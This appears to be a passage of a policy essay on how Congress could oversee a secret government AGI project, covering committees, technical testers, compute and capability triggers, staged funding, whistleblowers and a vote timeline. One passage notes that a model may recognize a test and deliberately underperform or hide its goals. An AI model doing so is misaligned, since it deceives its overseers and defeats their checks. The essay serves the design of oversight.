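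Congress could combine the two arrangements. A joint committee would receive every notice about the project and employ the technical staff, while the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees would keep control of their own bills. A few appropriators from each house should also sit on the joint committee. Otherwise the joint committee might spend years objecting to a program that other members kept funding, as the Senate Intelligence Committee did with the stealth satellite.

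The joint committee should be responsible for safety, and other committees for making the project succeed. This would avoid the JCAE's conflict between promoting a program and judging it. But a committee with no stake in the project's success may have little influence over it, and ambitious members may not want to join. Congress would therefore have to give the committee a formal role in releasing the project's money.

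Term limits would make it harder for members to grow too close to the project, but they would also remove members who had learned enough to ask good questions. Staggered six-year terms, with a third of the seats changing every two years, are a reasonable compromise if the staff is permanent.

### People who can test a model

From 1972 to 1995, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies for its committees. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding this in-house expertise, and Senator Van Hollen wants to bring the office back. A revived office could explain AI to members, but overseeing a secret project would also require people who can test its AI systems.

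These employees could work at the project's secure site. They would choose which of the project's tests to repeat and add some of their own, without taking away a copy of the model. Congress should own the computers they keep their notes on, because the CIA searched the Senate staff's side of a network that the agency had set up.

The staff would need training records, reports of accidents and private conversations with the researchers as well as test scores, because the scores alone could mislead them. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may recognize a test and deliberately do badly, or may hide its goals.

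Congress would struggle to hire AI experts, since AI companies pay far more. Many recruits would come from those companies and hope to return to them. Banning staff from working for the project's contractors for a year or two after they leave would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also put off applicants.

Auditors could check how much computing power and money the project had used, and whether its managers had followed their own safety procedures. Hastings-Woodhouse wants specialized internal auditors and a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each major decision. Internal teams would see more than outsiders, but they would work for the people they were judging. Congress should therefore name the Government Accountability Office (GAO) as an outside auditor in the law that sets up the project, and state that the intelligence agencies' usual grounds for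 refusing GAO auditors do not apply.

### What should set off a report?

Congress would need reporting triggers other than spending. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes requiring technical teams to report at regular intervals, after a set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows any capability on a list of dangerous capabilities.

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers "effective compute," which also counts improvements in algorithms. In 2025 OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. If a project's effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would require six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

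Capability is closer to what Congress cares about, but it is harder to define. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made companies report plans to train models above a certain size and share the results of safety tests, but it did not require particular tests or reports of particular abilities. A useful list of capabilities would need specific entries, such as "can carry out a month of AI research without human help," and experts would have to update it often.

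Deployment needs to trigger its own review, because the project's staff might use a model to write code or design its successor long before anyone outside the project heard of it. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board vote before such internal use, and again before the model got access to new systems or data.

If every trigger required a vote in Congress, members would soon stop paying attention. The threshold for a report should be well below the threshold for a decision, which would also warn the committee that a decision may be coming.

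### Waiting periods and expiring money

A waiting period before each major step would give Congress time to object. But under *Chadha*, Congress could stop the project only by passing a new law, so if it did nothing, the project would go ahead when the period ended.

Funding that expires has the opposite effect. Congress could fund the project one stage at a time and require a new law before the next stage began. If members did nothing, the project would stay at its current stage. Officials would then have a strong reason to keep Congress informed, as the War Department did in 1944.

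This rule would need two safeguards. First, money for security and safety research should continue, because an unrelated budget fight could otherwise leave a dangerous model unguarded. Second, Congress should state that a general clause in a spending bill does not count as approval, because such clauses kept the intelligence agencies running for years without an authorization act. A later Congress could still override that statement, but it would have to do so openly.

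### Dissenting staff and the public

Engineers would probably notice a problem before any manager or member of Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical disagreement and the employee can appeal. A representative could speak for an employee who wanted to remain anonymous.

She also points out a weakness in the law that protects contractors who report problems. The law covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

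Congress should add a direct route for safety complaints to reach the joint committee. Any complaint that the panel had not resolved within a week could go automatically to the committee's technical staff, so that no official could delay it as the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard was delayed. Some employees would use this route for personal grievances, and a few might use it to sabotage the project. But the staff could sort through the complaints, and a complaint alone would not stop anything.

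The public should eventually learn what the overseers did. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticizes nine private forums on AI that Schumer organized for senators in 2023. Technology executives had extraordinary access, and the Senate never published a full record. Hickok and Rotenberg believe the secrecy contributed to the failure of later AI bills, because voters did not understand why the bills mattered. That is hard to prove, and Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations. But they make a good comparison with the 9/11 Commission, which held public hearings on national security.

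The government could publish an AGI project's existence and yearly cost from the start. Edited versions of the committee's notices and hearings could follow after a year, without any passages the committee voted to keep secret. Details of how a model attacks computers might stay dangerous for longer, but by then it would usually be safe to disclose that the model had crossed a threshold and what the committee did about it. The United States has run a very large technical program openly before. Lawfare contrasts the secret, military-led Manhattan Project with the Apollo program, which took a similar share of national output but was public and led by civilians.

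### From a test result to a vote

Suppose Congress has adopted these rules, and a classified project is testing a model designed to find software flaws. The tests show that the model can also do AI research with little help, which is on the list of capabilities that require a decision. The project's managers want to let it work on its own successor. The law could set these deadlines:

| Day | Who acts | What they do |
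|---|---|---|
| 0 | Test team | Reports the result to the project's director, who freezes the model's training and access to other systems |
| 1 | Project director | Sends the same notice to the president, the expert board and every member of the joint committee |
| 3 | Project director | Gives the committee's technical staff the full results and supervised access to the model |
| 10 | Safety team | Submits its evidence that the next stage is safe, with any unresolved complaints attached |
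| 14 | Expert board | Votes on the next stage, which needs a supermajority |
| 18 | Committee's technical staff and GAO | Report their own findings on the model and on the project's use of money and computing power |
| 21 | Joint committee | Questions the project's managers and its internal critics in a closed hearing |
| 24 | Joint committee | Sends both houses a recommendation and a resolution to fund the next stage |
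| 30 | House and Senate | Vote on the resolution, with no amendments and no filibuster |

If both houses approve, the president signs the resolution and the next stage begins. If the board or either house refuses, the project can still study and guard the model, but it cannot use the model to build another one. The managers may try again with better evidence.

The public resolution would state only the stage number and the amount of money. Any member of Congress could read the reasons in a classified annex. If Congress were in recess, its leaders would have to recall members or let the project wait.

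The first notice should arrive quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the White House. In its first year, the system cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Congress could require that the joint committee receive AI warnings over the same network.

If an attack made the freeze dangerous, the president could certify in writing that the country needed the model for a particular defensive task, and then use it for up to 14 days. Every committee member would have to be told within 24 hours. The exception would not allow the project to train a more powerful model.

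### Leaks and the race with China

A committee the size of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with a similar staff, would let about 40 more people into a secret that thousands of employees and contractors might already share. None of the 40 would need a copy of the model, which is what a foreign government would most want to steal. These two points answer most worries about leaks well.

It does not solve the problem of the final vote, in which all 535 members would have to take part. Foreign governments would learn from the vote alone that the project had made an advance. Congress could partly disguise this by voting on a regular schedule, but a model might cross a threshold between votes.

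Delay is a more serious objection. If the project reached two decision points in a year, the procedure would take up to 60 days in total, or about a sixth of the year. The project would lose less time than that, because researchers could prepare data centers and continue safety tests in the meantime. Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses to be necessary anyway, since nobody can yet make a complete safety argument for models far more advanced than today's.

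But if China were only weeks behind, a month could matter, and no procedure can remove that risk. Congress can at least check whether the race is as close as officials believe. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was not close to having one. The joint committee should therefore receive intelligence on foreign AI projects directly from the analysts, including those who disagree with the main conclusion.

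### Capture and the president's powers

Separate committees, limited terms and independent staff would make capture less likely but would not eliminate it, because most people who understand advanced AI work or have worked for the companies that build it. An AI committee might also be biased against the project. Slotkin has called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, according to Popli, and a committee full of members who agreed with her might reject good evidence that a model was safe. A balance of parties and opinions would help, but the leaders who choose the members would have to want it.

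Members of Congress could not constitutionally sit on the expert board, because in 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of legislators that could veto decisions about Washington's airports. The president would have to appoint the experts and could probably fire them. The board would therefore give useful advice, but it would be a weak check on a determined president.

Stage-by-stage funding has a much stronger legal basis, since the Constitution gives Congress control of spending. A president might claim the right, as commander in chief, to use a model that already exists, even if the law required a wait. The president would have a much harder time claiming a right to spend money that Congress had refused. If the president used the model anyway, Congress could cut other funds or impeach, but neither would undo what the model had done.

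### Is the nuclear model the wrong one?

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that comparisons with nuclear weapons are leading AI policy astray. She accepts that the comparison highlights the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. American presidents can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can decide alone to release a powerful model. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, whereas much of the harm from AI could come later, when many people misuse a released model.

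One reply is that Congress could borrow an institution from the nuclear age without assuming that the technologies are alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, concludes that historical analogies can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially. A duty to inform, a permanent staff and yearly approval of spending would be as useful for overseeing a secret AI project as they were for reactors. Gibbons herself wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and waiting periods would provide it.

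This reply works for a government-owned project but is inadequate for one that a company owns and pays for, because Congress would have no funding to cut off.

Congress could narrow that gap by forbidding agencies to give an AI company classified data, security help or special treatment under export rules without first telling the joint committee. The company would then have to do without the government's help or accept that Congress would know about the arrangement. If it refused the help, only a law that regulated the company directly, such as a stronger version of the three bills, would cover its secret work.
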